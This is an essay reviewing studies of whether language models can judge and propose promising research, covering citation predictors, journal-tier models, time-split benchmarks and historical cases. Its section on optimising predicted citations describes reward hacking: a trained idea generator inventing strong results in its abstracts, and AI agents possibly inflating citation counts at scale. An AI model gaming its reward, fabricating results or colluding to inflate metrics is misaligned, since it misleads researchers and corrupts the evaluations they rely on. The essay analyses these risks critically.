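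A high score on old papers may also come from memory. The Judge explained one correct choice by writing that the software library Open3D had more than 10,000 citations, and in explaining another it described a technique from particle physics as a standard tool. Both explanations rely on what happened after the papers were published. The 2025 papers are a better test, and the best evidence comes from the 194 pairs published between September and December, after the underlying model was released. Training raised accuracy on those pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%, and memory of the papers cannot explain that gain. But Tong and colleagues counted the citations in July 2026, when these papers were less than a year old. The result is therefore good evidence of early reception and weak evidence of lasting influence.

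The ICLR result is some evidence that the Judge recognises quality, since reviewers had read the papers, but the pairs are easy. Tong and colleagues dropped papers on which the reviewers disagreed or felt unsure, then paired papers from the best-rated tenth with papers from the worst-rated tenth. The median gap in ratings was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. One pair matched a theoretical analysis of graph neural networks that reviewers gave top marks with a rejected paper on a sentiment dictionary for Amharic.

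The online attention score counts mentions in social media, news, blogs, patents and policy documents, and Tong and colleagues say that it does not measure scientific quality. The Judge did better on this score than on citations. The two sets of pairs differ, so this doesn't prove that the Judge is better at predicting publicity, but the result is consistent with the Judge having learned what gets noticed.

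Two further tests check whether the Judge relies on simple shortcuts. The first uses 541 pairs of papers, each pair from the same computer science professor, quarter and subcategory. The second uses 245 pairs with closely related abstracts, as measured by a language model that turns text into numerical vectors. Training raised accuracy on these tests by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so the Judge has learned more than which professors and broad topics are popular. The tests don't rule out that it favors fashionable methods, which can differ between papers on the same topic.

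The Judge's written explanations suggest that fashion plays a part in its choices, though such explanations don't always reflect what drives a model's answer. It chose Google's report on Gemini 2.5 over a tool for extracting information from documents, citing the report's "brand power" as one reason. It chose a report on the language model Kimi k1.5 over a formally verified learning method, which it described as important but niche. The Judge's task was to pick the paper with more citations, so these were sensible reasons, but they would be poor reasons for choosing a project.

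### Why TastyBench found the opposite

In December 2025, a few months before the Judge appeared, *TastyBench* reported that leading models were bad at predicting citations. It distinguishes strategic taste (picking a problem) from tactical taste (designing and interpreting experiments) and tests only the first. It uses *citation velocity*, the rate at which a paper gains citations over its first 15 months, as its standard.

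The test used 38 papers from early 2024, all on reinforcement learning methods for improving language models at mathematics, coding and reasoning. A language model summarised the core idea of each paper without its results. Other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, then ranked the ideas by comparing them in pairs. The rankings had little relation to citation velocity, even when the models were told that only citations mattered. Longer summaries did not help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, the correlation reached 0.525.

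Differences between the tests probably explain most of the gap between the results on *TastyBench* and on the Judge's benchmark. Special training can't explain it, because general models did well on the Judge's benchmark without any. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 72.7% on the earlier 728 pairs, and it is only one version newer than GPT-5.1, which did poorly on *TastyBench*.

The choice of pairs alone could explain much of the difference between the two results. If a judge's ratings and the true citation rates both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.525 means that the judge orders about 68% of all pairs correctly. The same judge would be right just over 80% of the time on pairs whose citation rates are two standard deviations apart, which is close to Scientific Judge's score. *TastyBench* set no minimum gap between the papers it compared. All 38 had at least 20 citations and dealt with one narrow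 topic, so many of the comparisons must have been close. In Scientific Judge's main test, the more cited paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other.

The other big difference is that *TastyBench* tried to hide the results. The abstract of the Kimi k1.5 report includes the result that the model matches OpenAI's o1, so the Judge can see that the project worked, which a researcher deciding whether to start it would not know. The Judge's accuracy therefore partly measures how well it predicts the reception of finished work, which is easier than choosing what to work on. Removing the results from the Judge's test abstracts, and then narrowing the citation gaps step by step, would show how much each difference matters.

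*TastyBench* is closer to the decision that a working researcher faces, but it is a small study, presented as an early update. It has no human baseline, so the poor scores may only mean that the task is nearly impossible. Every paper in it had already attracted some attention, so it could not test whether a model is good at rejecting hopeless ideas.

### Training on journal decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object to citations as a training signal because they depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and do not exist yet when somebody has to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing. Gong and colleagues trained models on editors' decisions instead.

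One study sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers. A model then had to predict from a short pitch which tier of journal had published the paper. The pitches contained only the research question and its theoretical framing, without methods, results or names. This removes the main advantage that the Judge gets from reading abstracts.

In management research, the best trained model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A majority vote among 48 journal editors and board members was right 41.6% of the time, excluding pitches on which they tied. Eleven leading general models averaged 31.1%. In the other fields, the best trained models scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

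The small trained model had an advantage over the editors and the general models because it had been trained on 4,479 examples of which pitches belonged in which tier, so its result doesn't establish that it has better taste than the editors of the field's journals. Six of the eleven general models never used the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into a single tier. Errors like these may occur only because a model hasn't learned where the boundaries between tiers are.

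A second test supports that reading. When the models only had to pick which of two pitches came from the higher tier, a trained version of GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% before its training and 74.0% to 78.7% for three leading general models. The trained model's advantage of 28 points shrinks to between 6 and 10. The editors did not take the pairwise test, but they might also have done much better on it, since they hardly agreed on exact tiers but agreed moderately on which pitches were better.

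Evidence from finance also suggests that general models can partly predict what journals accept. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) finds that papers scored one standard deviation higher by a model were 44% more likely to appear in one of the top three finance journals within two years. The base rate was 6.5%, so the increase was 2.9 percentage points. The scores are therefore useful for comparing large groups of papers but only weakly predict where any one paper will be published.

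Journal decisions come sooner than citations, and they are made by people who have read the work. But they still reflect a field's preferences, and Gong and colleagues warn that a model may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. Those preferences also change. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent papers, while the same kind of model trained on recent papers scored 58.3%. The older model also predicted the top tier about 50% too often, because journals had become harder to get into. Journal tiers are also not fully independent of citations, since Gong and colleagues checked their tiers against measures of citation impact in seven of the eight fields.

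### Two papers with the same citations

Neither signal measures what would have happened without the paper. Suppose papers A and B each receive 300 citations over ten years. A rival team had the same result as A and would have published it a month later. Nobody else was working on B's problem, and it would have gone unsolved for another six years. The definition gives both papers the same impact because it only adds up the citations they received.

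This pair would not be in the Judge's data, because Tong and colleagues dropped pairs with similar citation counts. If B had 200 citations instead, the pair would qualify for training, and its label would train the model to prefer A. To compare the papers' counterfactual value, suppose each citation represents one use of the result and the uses are spread evenly over the ten years. Without A, its readers would have waited a month for the rival's version and lost 2.5 uses, whereas B's readers would have waited six years without it and lost 120. B therefore made 48 times as much difference, even though the label favours A.

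This comparison favors citations because it assumes each one reflects a real use. It also slightly undervalues A, because a second team's result can serve as confirmation. Correcting for either would not come close to closing the gap.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often highly cited papers also have rivals. They probably often do, since a crowded topic supplies both citations and rivals. If so, training on citations tends to favor papers with less counterfactual value. There are exceptions, such as Open3D, a tool that many researchers used and whose citations may well be a fair sign of how much they would have missed it. But the labels don't distinguish papers like this from those cited heavily because their topic is crowded, so more pairs of the same kind would not help the Judge tell them apart.

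### The tournament that trains the Thinker

The Thinker receives the title and abstract of a recent paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up project. There is no correct answer to score it against, so Tong and colleagues hold a tournament. For each starting paper, the Thinker writes eight ideas. A small version of the Judge, with 4 billion parameters, compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. Each idea's reward is its share of wins,

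r = (number of wins) / 7.

An idea that beats five of the other seven scores about 0.71. Training then makes the Thinker more likely to write ideas like the winners. With 4,000 starting papers, the process takes about 112,000 comparisons.

The small Judge is less accurate than the large one. A public version, *SciJudge-4B-2605*, scores 77.3% on the main test, up from 58.1% before training. Comparing ideas is easier than giving each one an absolute score, but it makes the average reward in every group one half, however good or bad the ideas are. If all eight ideas in a group are hopeless, the least hopeless can still win the full reward. The Thinker therefore learns to beat its own other attempts and gets no signal that a paper has no follow-up worth pursuing.

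To evaluate the Thinker, Tong and colleagues had it and its untrained base model each write one idea for each of 200 papers. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) then voted on which idea would get more citations. The 30B Thinker won 81.5% of the comparisons, and 83.0% on papers from later in 2025.

Tong and colleagues also trained a Thinker with a judge that had never learned from citations. It won 73.0% of its comparisons with the base model, 23 points more than the 50% expected if the two were equal. The Thinker trained with the citation-trained judge gained 31.5 points, so citation training added 8.5. On the later papers, it added 12.5. With 200 comparisons per test, the first difference is about two standard errors and the second about three, so citation training probably helps. However, most of the gain seems to come from learning to write what language models consider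 citable.

Language models also decide the winners. Tong and colleagues tested this panel of models on real pairs from their benchmark, and it was right 84.4% of the time. This check is useful, but a panel that recognises citable papers may still overrate invented abstracts. The panel answers the same question that the reward model answered during training, so the two may share weaknesses.

One of the published examples starts from a paper on financial reasoning. The base model proposed a system that detects incomplete financial data and requests the missing information. The Thinker proposed MarketFlow, which would continually adjust a model using live market data. All three judges voted for MarketFlow, citing reasons that included its "trending" methods and its fit with current research. MarketFlow may be the better project, but these reasons mostly concern its appeal to researchers. A bank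 with incomplete records might well prefer the base model's proposal.

Nobody carried out either idea, but according to the MarketFlow abstract, the system makes fewer reasoning errors than existing models and achieves high accuracy in compliance checks. The base model's abstract contains similar claims, because the models were instructed to write something that reads like a normal paper's abstract. The Judge learned from real abstracts, in which such claims usually rest on experiments. In the tournament, a model can make its idea look stronger by inventing better results. Removing the results from the abstracts, as Gong and colleagues did with their pitches, would be a simple improvement.

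Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real impact, and they suggest carrying out some of the ideas. The experiment is good evidence that training changed which ideas language models choose, but the evidence that it made the ideas better will remain weak until someone carries them out.

### Optimising for predicted citations

A predictor can be accurate on ordinary papers and still be a bad target for optimization. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The table adapts a small numerical example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), keeping its numbers but changing the labels to describe a model that writes three kinds of research idea. The reward is 60% worth and 40% fashion.

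| Kind of idea | How often the model writes it | Worth | Fashion | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hyped | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A model that fully maximizes the reward will write only hyped ideas, and the average worth of its ideas will fall from 0.74 to 0.40. Before training, hyped ideas are so rare that when two ideas of different kinds are chosen at random, the one with the higher reward is also more worthwhile about 92% of the time. That is higher than the Judge's 82.7%, which measures only how well it predicts citations. A test on existing papers would have revealed little of the problem, because it would have included few papers like those the trained model produces.

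Real training usually stops before that point. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high reward goes with real quality early in training. *CHASE* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which further training against a learned reward eventually lowered the score on a separate measure that stood in for the truth. Training on citations may therefore improve a model's ideas at first and later make them worse. It is hard to tell whether the Thinker has reached that later stage, because the penalty that holds it close to its base model is thirty times smaller than the one used for the Judge, and its evaluation has no measure of quality separate from predicted citations.

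*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) analyses how an agent facing a fixed evaluation shifts effort from qualities the evaluation omits to those it includes. For an agent rewarded for attracting citations, the neglected qualities would include counterfactual value, feasibility and patience in checking results that nobody will question. The agent need not intend to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

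Human researchers face a similar temptation. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) lists ways they could inflate a new citation score, such as asking strangers for citations or arranging to cite each other. It notes that similar tricks already exist for older scores. AI agents that write papers could do the same on a much larger scale, and the next version of the Judge would then learn from the inflated counts.

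Agents trained on one shared judge could also crowd into the same topics. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) finds that language models' ideas already cluster around a few patterns, while human papers are more diverse. *TIGER* (2026) and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) focus on the tastes of individual researchers instead, which might at least give agents different preferences. Another option is to replace citations with the judgement of experienced researchers, as *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does for AI safety proposals.

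### Where a citation predictor helps

Most of these problems become much smaller when a person uses the predictor as one source of information. The most promising use is filtering, because the Judge does well on papers that are far apart. Other systems show the same pattern. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, trained models to predict the judgements of experts who recommend published papers. The best model was more than 80% accurate at predicting whether the experts had recommended a paper, but less than 50% accurate on finer tasks such as predicting how highly they had rated it.

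Suppose an AI system produces 100 ideas, of which 10 are strong, and a filter classifies both strong and weak ideas correctly 80% of the time. The filter will pass 8 strong ideas and 18 weak ones, so a researcher has 26 ideas to read instead of 100 and loses only two strong ones. Relying on the filter to pick the best idea would be much less sensible, since more than two-thirds of the ideas it passes are weak. The two lost ideas may be unusual ones that a model trained on past preferences was likely to miss, so a random sample of the rejects would be worth reading.

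When Gong and colleagues kept only the 10% of predictions their models were most confident in, average accuracy across the eight fields rose to 94.6%. They propose using the models for the clear cases and leaving the rest to human reviewers. But the 94.6% is accuracy at predicting the journal's tier, so a confident rejection means that the idea would probably be published in a low-tier journal, though it may still be a good idea.

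A predictor can also give a newcomer to a field a first estimate. A physicist moving into economics may not know which questions economists consider settled or which methods they trust, and a model trained on economics papers has learned much of this. But the training papers need to come from the right field. On biology preprints, which the Judge had not trained on, its accuracy fell to 70.6%, only 5.6 points above the untrained model. Training a 30B version only on computer science papers lowered its accuracy on mathematics from 70.5% to 63.9%. The newcomer would still have to find out who else is working on the question, and a high predicted citation count is a good reason to check.

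## IdeaTaste and HindSight: scoring ideas by later publications

Tong and colleagues used language models to judge Scientific Thinker's ideas. A time-split test instead scores a generated idea by looking for similar papers published after the system's cutoff date. A match is better evidence that the idea is good than a language model's opinion, because somebody thought the published work was worth months of effort. An idea that nobody published is much harder to interpret.

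### How HindSight scores an idea

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) used a cutoff of June 2023 and ten AI topics, such as diffusion models and the alignment of language models. Two generators, both using Meta's open model Llama 3.3, produced 100 ideas each. One started each idea from an existing paper and searched for related work from before the cutoff. The other received only the topic name.

Jiang compared the 200 ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months, using a program that converts texts into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Papers with a similarity of at least 0.96 counted as matches. Each matching paper has an impact of

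h = 0.6c + 0.4v,

where c is its citation count, rescaled to run from 0 for the least cited paper in the pool to 1 for the most cited. The other term, v, is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 if it did not. An idea receives the impact of its best match, or zero if it has none.

A separate language model, Qwen3-32B, also rated the ideas and gave the two generators nearly identical averages, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. On HindSight, the generator that searched the literature scored 0.297, about 2.5 times the other's 0.119.

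Most of this gap arises because the searching generator's ideas matched a later publication 81% of the time, compared with 42% for the other generator's. Among matched ideas, the average scores were about 0.37 and 0.28, a ratio of only 1.3. Citations seem to have mattered little, since the median idea from the searching generator scored 0.403, and 0.4 of that is almost certainly the credit for a conference paper. HindSight therefore mostly measures whether an idea resembles something that a leading conference accepted. An idea that starts from a real paper has an advantage because it will tend to resemble that paper's other successors.

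The size of the gap also depends on the similarity threshold. At 0.93, nearly every idea matches and the ratio is 1.1, while at 0.965 the ratio is 3.8. The searching generator was ahead throughout that range, so its lead is more certain than the figure of 2.5.

The test was less strict than it looks because Llama 3.3's training data runs to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so the model may have learned from some of the papers it was meant to anticipate. Those six months would be a safety margin, as Jiang presents them, only if the training data had ended six months before the cutoff. One of the best matches was an idea for controlling image generators that closely resembled IP-Adapter, a paper published in August 2023 with 1,397 citations. Both idea generators used the same model, so memory alone does not explain the gap between their scores, but it may have raised both.

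### Novel ideas that nobody published

Among the searching generator's ideas, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower on HindSight, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang infers that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research.

Jiang's negative correlation doesn't show that the judge overvalues novel ideas, because the score gives an unpublished idea zero whatever its merits. Suppose there are 100 ideas close to current work and 100 far from it, with equally many good ones in each group. Over the next 30 months, researchers publish about 65 of the close ideas and 35 of the distant ones, because more people are in a position to think of the close ones. A judge that never made a mistake about novelty would rate all the distant ideas higher, and its ratings would have a correlation of −0.30 with whether an idea matched. This is almost the same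 as Jiang's figure, even though this judge doesn't overvalue any of the ideas.

The correlation shows that a high novelty rating is a poor predictor of what people will publish, at least for this generator. For the other generator, the correlation was −0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance.

Jiang may still be right that the judge overvalued some of the ideas. It gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of agents, which Jiang considers too broad to publish, and a language model could plausibly overrate grand proposals. But Jiang classes 60 of the 200 ideas as "overhyped" because the judge scored them high and HindSight scored them low, which assumes that the judge was wrong. To show that it was, someone would have to examine the ideas and find them poor. Jiang grants elsewhere that a score of zero does not make an idea bad and that the method may undervalue revolutionary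 work, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger conclusion that the judge overvalued these ideas.

### IdeaTaste: agents against a whole field

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test in four areas of AI: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. Agents running on six language models searched the literature in these areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Some agents received only a definition of their area. Others also received a topic, a summary of the area's work in 2025, or access to earlier agents' proposals. Zhong and colleagues compared the proposals with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026, then asked people to look at the proposals that matched none of these papers.

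Their first measure compares reference lists. It divides the number of papers that two lists share by the number of different papers across both. If a proposal and a published paper each cite 20 earlier papers and have 5 in common, the overlap is 5 out of 35, or 14%. Zhong and colleagues average each proposal's overlap with its closest published paper, and each published paper's overlap with its closest proposal. They combine the two averages so that the result is high only if both are, which means a system can't do well by writing hundreds of proposals in one small area of the field.

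The second measure compares ideas. A language model summarises every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compares each published paper with the five proposals most similar to it and records which of the paper's headings match at least one of them. Rarer matches get more weight, so a shared research plan adds far more to the score than a shared type of contribution. The score is the weighted share of the published papers' headings that have a match.

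Zhong and colleagues also applied both measures to the 2026 papers, comparing each paper with the rest, and called the result the human level. The agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no group of agents reached half of it on either. Telling the agents more about their area changed how varied their reading was but hardly changed these scores. When given a topic, four of the six models cited more varied literature than the human papers did, but no group's ideas were as varied as those in the human papers.

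These percentages probably make the agents look somewhat worse than they are. Someone writing a paper in July 2026 could read papers from that spring, whereas the agents' library ended in December. Research groups also follow up their own work, which makes human papers resemble each other. There were also far more human papers than proposals, since each group of agents wrote only 300. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of this difference in numbers by enlarging some groups to as much as 17 times their original size, but the scores levelled off well below the human level.

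Memory of the test papers does not seem to have helped the models, unlike in HindSight. Two of the six models finished training before 2026, so they could not have learned from any of the test papers. These two matched more human ideas than the four newer models, reaching 26% of the human level compared with 14% for the newer ones.

The agents came closest to the human papers on what to study and why. In machine learning systems, the groups running on Llama 4 Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025, matched 7% to 12% of the papers on the problem but only about 1% on the approach. Some of this drop is natural because approaches are more specific than problems. The human papers also matched each other less often on the approach (4%) than on the problem (28%).

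A proposal can be useful even if its approach differs from the published one. A mixture-of-experts model divides its work among many smaller networks, and a device with little memory has to keep fetching them from slow storage. A team of researchers retrained the part of the model that chooses the networks so that it would reuse recent ones more often. One proposal had the same plan and counted as a match. Another left the model unchanged and used the topic of the request to predict which networks to fetch in advance. It did not match on the approach, although the field could well use both solutions.

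### Overlooked or weak?

An unmatched proposal may be a good idea that the field overlooked or a poor one that researchers had reason to avoid. To find out which, Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 people with reviewing experience and gave them 192 documents, half AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without revealing which were which. Half of the proposals matched a paper, and half of the papers matched a proposal. Every document received two reviews. The table gives the average scores, rescaled to 0–100.

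| Documents (48 of each) | Expected success | Feasibility | Contribution | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that match a paper | 54.2 | 66.2 | 45.5 | 39.2 |
| Proposals that match none | 46.6 | 61.5 | 45.1 | 37.9 |
| Papers that match a proposal | 69.0 | 74.5 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Papers that match none | 72.4 | 76.3 | 54.5 | 49.0 |

Zhong and colleagues read these scores as a sign that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. They cite expected success, on which unmatched proposals trail unmatched papers by 26 points, while matched proposals trail matched papers by only 15. But nearly a third of the difference between those gaps arises because the unmatched papers scored higher than the matched ones. The comparison also favors the papers, because reviewers read each document's abstract, and a published abstract usually reports that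 the method worked, while a proposal has no results yet.

It is fairer to compare the two groups of proposals with each other. Reviewers rated each proposal's chance of success by choosing a probability band, and their scores convert to an average of about 43% for the matched proposals and 37% for the unmatched ones. The two groups' scores for contribution and overall rating are almost the same. So there is some evidence that unmatched proposals are less likely to work, but none here that their results would matter less. The lower chance of success makes sense if researchers avoid projects they expect to fail.

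Even the 7.6-point difference in expected success could be due to chance. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across documents, which is plausible on a five-step scale, the difference between two groups of 48 has a standard error of about 5 points. The matched group is also mixed, since some of its proposals have only the research problem in common with the published paper.

An average score is a poor way to look for overlooked opportunities because they are expected to be rare. If one unmatched proposal in 50 were excellent, a sample of 48 would have a 38% chance of containing none, and a single excellent one would barely move the average. Individual scores varied widely. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal 75 overall and mistook it for a human-written paper. A published paper that no proposal matched received 25 from one of its reviewers.

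A proposal may lack a match simply because somebody had already done the work. Zhong and colleagues checked this in automated research for the agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open Chinese model. By the same weighted measure, the proposals repeated 4% to 6% of the content of earlier papers, while the 2026 papers repeated 10%. So most of the unmatched proposals were probably not old ideas.

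Whether a laboratory should prefer the matched proposals depends on whether it counts what others will do. If the reviewers' scores are taken at face value, a hundred matched proposals would produce about 43 successes and a hundred unmatched ones about 37. But other people published work like the matched proposals within eight months. Suppose every success is equally useful for ten years. Even if the laboratory somehow beat the others by a year, it would add only a tenth of each matched result's useful life, equivalent to 4.3 full results, while the unmatched proposals would add up to 37. The real ratio would be smaller, because many matches are loose and somebody may yet take up the unmatched ideas. Still, doing work that others are not already doing is worth a slightly lower chance of success.

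A higher match rate also did not mean higher quality when the models were compared. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer but received the highest rating of the six models, 46.9, which was close to the papers' 49.5. It also scored above the papers on contribution. The ranking is rough because each model supplied only 16 documents, but it is a reason not to choose a model by its match rate.

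### Breadth and the choice of judge

The breadth ratings that Li and colleagues collected for IdeaForecastBench suggest how much a system might gain by proposing vague ideas. The broadest of the 832 rated forecasts matched 41% of the time and the narrowest 21%. These groups also differ in model and topic, so breadth may not explain the whole difference. Vagueness might also explain why Llama 4 Scout had a high match rate but low ratings.

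HindSight seems to have the opposite bias. Jiang found that the abstract proposals for "holistic frameworks" were the ones that did not match any particular paper closely enough. The same vague idea could therefore score higher or lower depending on how the examiners define a match.

Whether a paper counts as a match also depends on who applies the definition. In an example from Li and colleagues, the forecast was an automated search for conversations that get a model to break its safety rules, with a planner choosing the tactics. A paper whose system chose from seven known attacks counted as a match, but one whose system discovered its own strategies did not. Reasonable people could disagree about either decision. When eight annotators labelled similar pairs for an earlier version of the study, their agreement was 0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

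Language models also disagree about what counts as a match. When judging a forecaster that Li and colleagues had trained, GPT-4.1-mini reported at least one match in 54.5% of rounds and Qwen3.5-9B in only 29.6%. Qwen3.5-9B returned no usable verdicts in 72 of the 624 rounds, but counting a match in every one of those would raise its figure only to 41%. Failed verdicts in other rounds may account for some of the remaining gap.

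The judge in IdeaTaste seems more reliable. On 40 pairs of documents, it agreed with the majority of three annotators 87.5% of the time about the problem and the approach, but only 70% of the time about the motivation and 72.5% about the research plan. Guessing would have given about 50%. This judge may be good enough to compare systems on the same test, but match rates from different benchmarks can't be compared.

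### Carrying out the proposals

If resemblance to later papers is a sign of quality, training a model to write proposals that resemble them should lead to better research. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on papers from 2024 and tested them against papers from 2025. Each model received a research question from a 2025 paper and up to five earlier papers cited there, so it did not have to find a problem itself. A language model scored the proposal's resemblance to each of the ten most similar 2025 papers, and the highest of these became the proposal's score. Training raised the average score for one version of Qwen2.5 from 63.0 to 69.7.

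Graduate students with reviewing experience also compared 60 of the trained model's proposals with proposals reconstructed from published papers on the same questions. They preferred the model's proposal 25 times and the reconstructed one 25 times, with 10 ties. Three students judged each pair and rarely all agreed, so many of the choices must have been close.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent carry out two high-scoring proposals, which provides more direct evidence than any match. The first proposal has a language model try several styles of reasoning on a problem and pick the answer its attempts agree on most. They report a gain of 4.17% on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 48 correct answers out of 100 with the best existing method they tried to 50 with the new one. That difference is well within chance. The new method also called the model about 14 times per problem,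 compared with 5 for the older method, which might have gained as much from the extra calls. On a set of logic puzzles, the new method scored lower, 88 to 92.

The second proposal merges several specialised models into one, discarding more of their specialised changes in layers where the models conflict. Compared with discarding the same share in every layer, it answered nine, one, zero and four more questions correctly on four language tests of 200 questions each. On image classification, it improved accuracy from 42.5% to 49.3%, but another existing method reached 53.0%. The idea works and may be a modest improvement in some settings.

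The two projects show that the proposals were specific enough to carry out and sensible enough to give ordinary results. They can't show that resemblance to later papers predicts success, because both proposals had high scores. A better test would be to carry out a random sample of high-scoring and low-scoring proposals on equal budgets and have people who don't know the scores assess the results. This would also address the question IdeaTaste's reviewers could only guess at, because the low-scoring sample would include ideas that nobody published.

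### What a match shows

A match with a later paper shows that the idea was within reach of a system that had the earlier literature, and that somebody chose to work on it. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how reachable a published idea is. One model generates multiple-choice questions about a paper it has not seen and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, which has a summary of the paper, selects the answers. Selecting an answer with probability p provides −log₂ p bits of information, so confirming an answer with probability one half provides one bit and supplying a one-in-a-thousand answer provides about ten.

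For 87 prominent deep learning papers from May to September 2026, the best single model needed a median of 69.9 bits of help to reach the core idea, and three models combined needed 55.8. Wen and colleagues prove that a model that needs K bits would reach the idea unaided with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ, which is about one in 60 quadrillion for 55.8 bits. The true probability may be much higher, and the figure is for reaching one particular paper's idea. Wen and colleagues point out that a model can write well even though making it produce one particular text would take thousands of bits.

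Similarly, the lack of a match is weak evidence against an idea. There are far more possible projects than researchers to carry them out, so a good idea can easily go unpublished for a few years.

A system with a perfect score, whose every proposal matched a paper from the following months, would have proposed only work that was already under way. In Khosrowi's terms, it could accelerate research but not expand it. HindSight makes this problem worse by giving the most credit for matching highly cited papers, whose topics are often crowded.

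The value of the acceleration depends on how long after the cutoff the matching paper appeared. Many of the papers in IdeaTaste came out so soon after the cutoff that work on them must have started before it, so a proposal matching one of them would have saved little or no time. A match two years into HindSight's window could have saved a lot of time.

Wang and colleagues accept that a model trained only to resemble future papers will drift towards mainstream work, and they recommend combining their score with one that rewards novelty or diversity. A system whose proposals never match later papers is also worrying, because it may be unable to distinguish feasible ideas from infeasible ones. A match rate can help catch this failure, but a developer who keeps raising the rate will eventually remove the proposals that nobody else would have made.

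## Neural networks and messenger RNA: value the field passed over

For years, few researchers wanted to work on neural networks or messenger RNA vaccines. In both cases the doubters had a good technical reason at first, and some of them kept to it after new results had weakened it. People often tell these histories as proof that nobody should trust a field's consensus, which is a stronger conclusion than the records support.

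### Neural networks, 1990s to 2012

A neural network is a program made of many simple units that pass signals to each other, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes neural networks as a minority programme that an earlier consensus had largely discarded. It cites a 2015 review in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had led the minority. According to the review, most machine learning researchers had given up on neural networks by the late 1990s, and specialists in vision and speech ignored them. The usual objection was that training, which reduces error in small steps, would get stuck at a poor solution that no small step could improve.

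LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote their review after their side of the debate had won, so it is better evidence of what the objection was than of how fairly referees and funders applied it. Contrary to the usual story, the review also reports that by the late 1990s a system built around a neural network was reading more than 10% of the cheques in the United States. The method already worked commercially on a narrow task, and the open question was whether it would work on harder ones.

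The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research brought together a group around Hinton, who had long thought that machines should learn roughly as brains do. Around 2006, the group revived interest in neural networks with a way of training them one layer at a time. Graphics chips then made training ten to twenty times faster, and by 2009 neural networks were setting records in speech recognition. AlexNet, a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, changed opinion in computer vision in 2012. It failed to name the right object in five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry in the contest.

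A popularity forecaster trained on the literature of 2000 would probably have predicted little growth for neural networks, and for several years it would have been right. The evidence available then could have supported a slightly better judgement. The cheque reader worked and computers were getting faster at a well-known rate, so there was a case for keeping a few groups on the problem, though not for moving the whole field, because nobody knew how much data or computing power the harder tasks would need. The speech results made the case much stronger, and vision researchers had about three years to notice them before AlexNet.

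### Messenger RNA, 1989 to 2020

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions cells use to build proteins. A patient given the right mRNA could make a missing protein, or a harmless piece of a virus that prepares the immune system for the whole virus. *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in medicine, dates the first proposals to use mRNA this way to more than 30 years earlier.

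Rockefeller University's *Katalin Karikó* recounts how the cardiologist Elliot Barnathan hired Karikó, a biochemist, at the University of Pennsylvania in 1989. The two gave human cells in a dish the mRNA for a protein that helps break down blood clots, and the cells made plenty of working protein. Other teams had already injected mRNA into rodents and obtained protein. But mRNA is unstable and every material for packaging it had drawbacks, so the early enthusiasm faded. Reviewers repeatedly rejected Karikó's grant applications.

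The doubters were right that mRNA therapy faced a serious obstacle. An animal's immune system recognises injected mRNA as foreign and sets off inflammation that breaks it down (Rey, 2023). In 1995 the university demoted Karikó, whose superiors thought her mRNA work unproductive (Times Higher Education, *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel*). Barnathan kept supporting her, and when he left in 1997 David Langer hired her (Academy of Achievement). Barnathan told Stars and Stripes (2023) that she worked on one problem after another, many of them incremental, always aiming to turn mRNA into a therapy.

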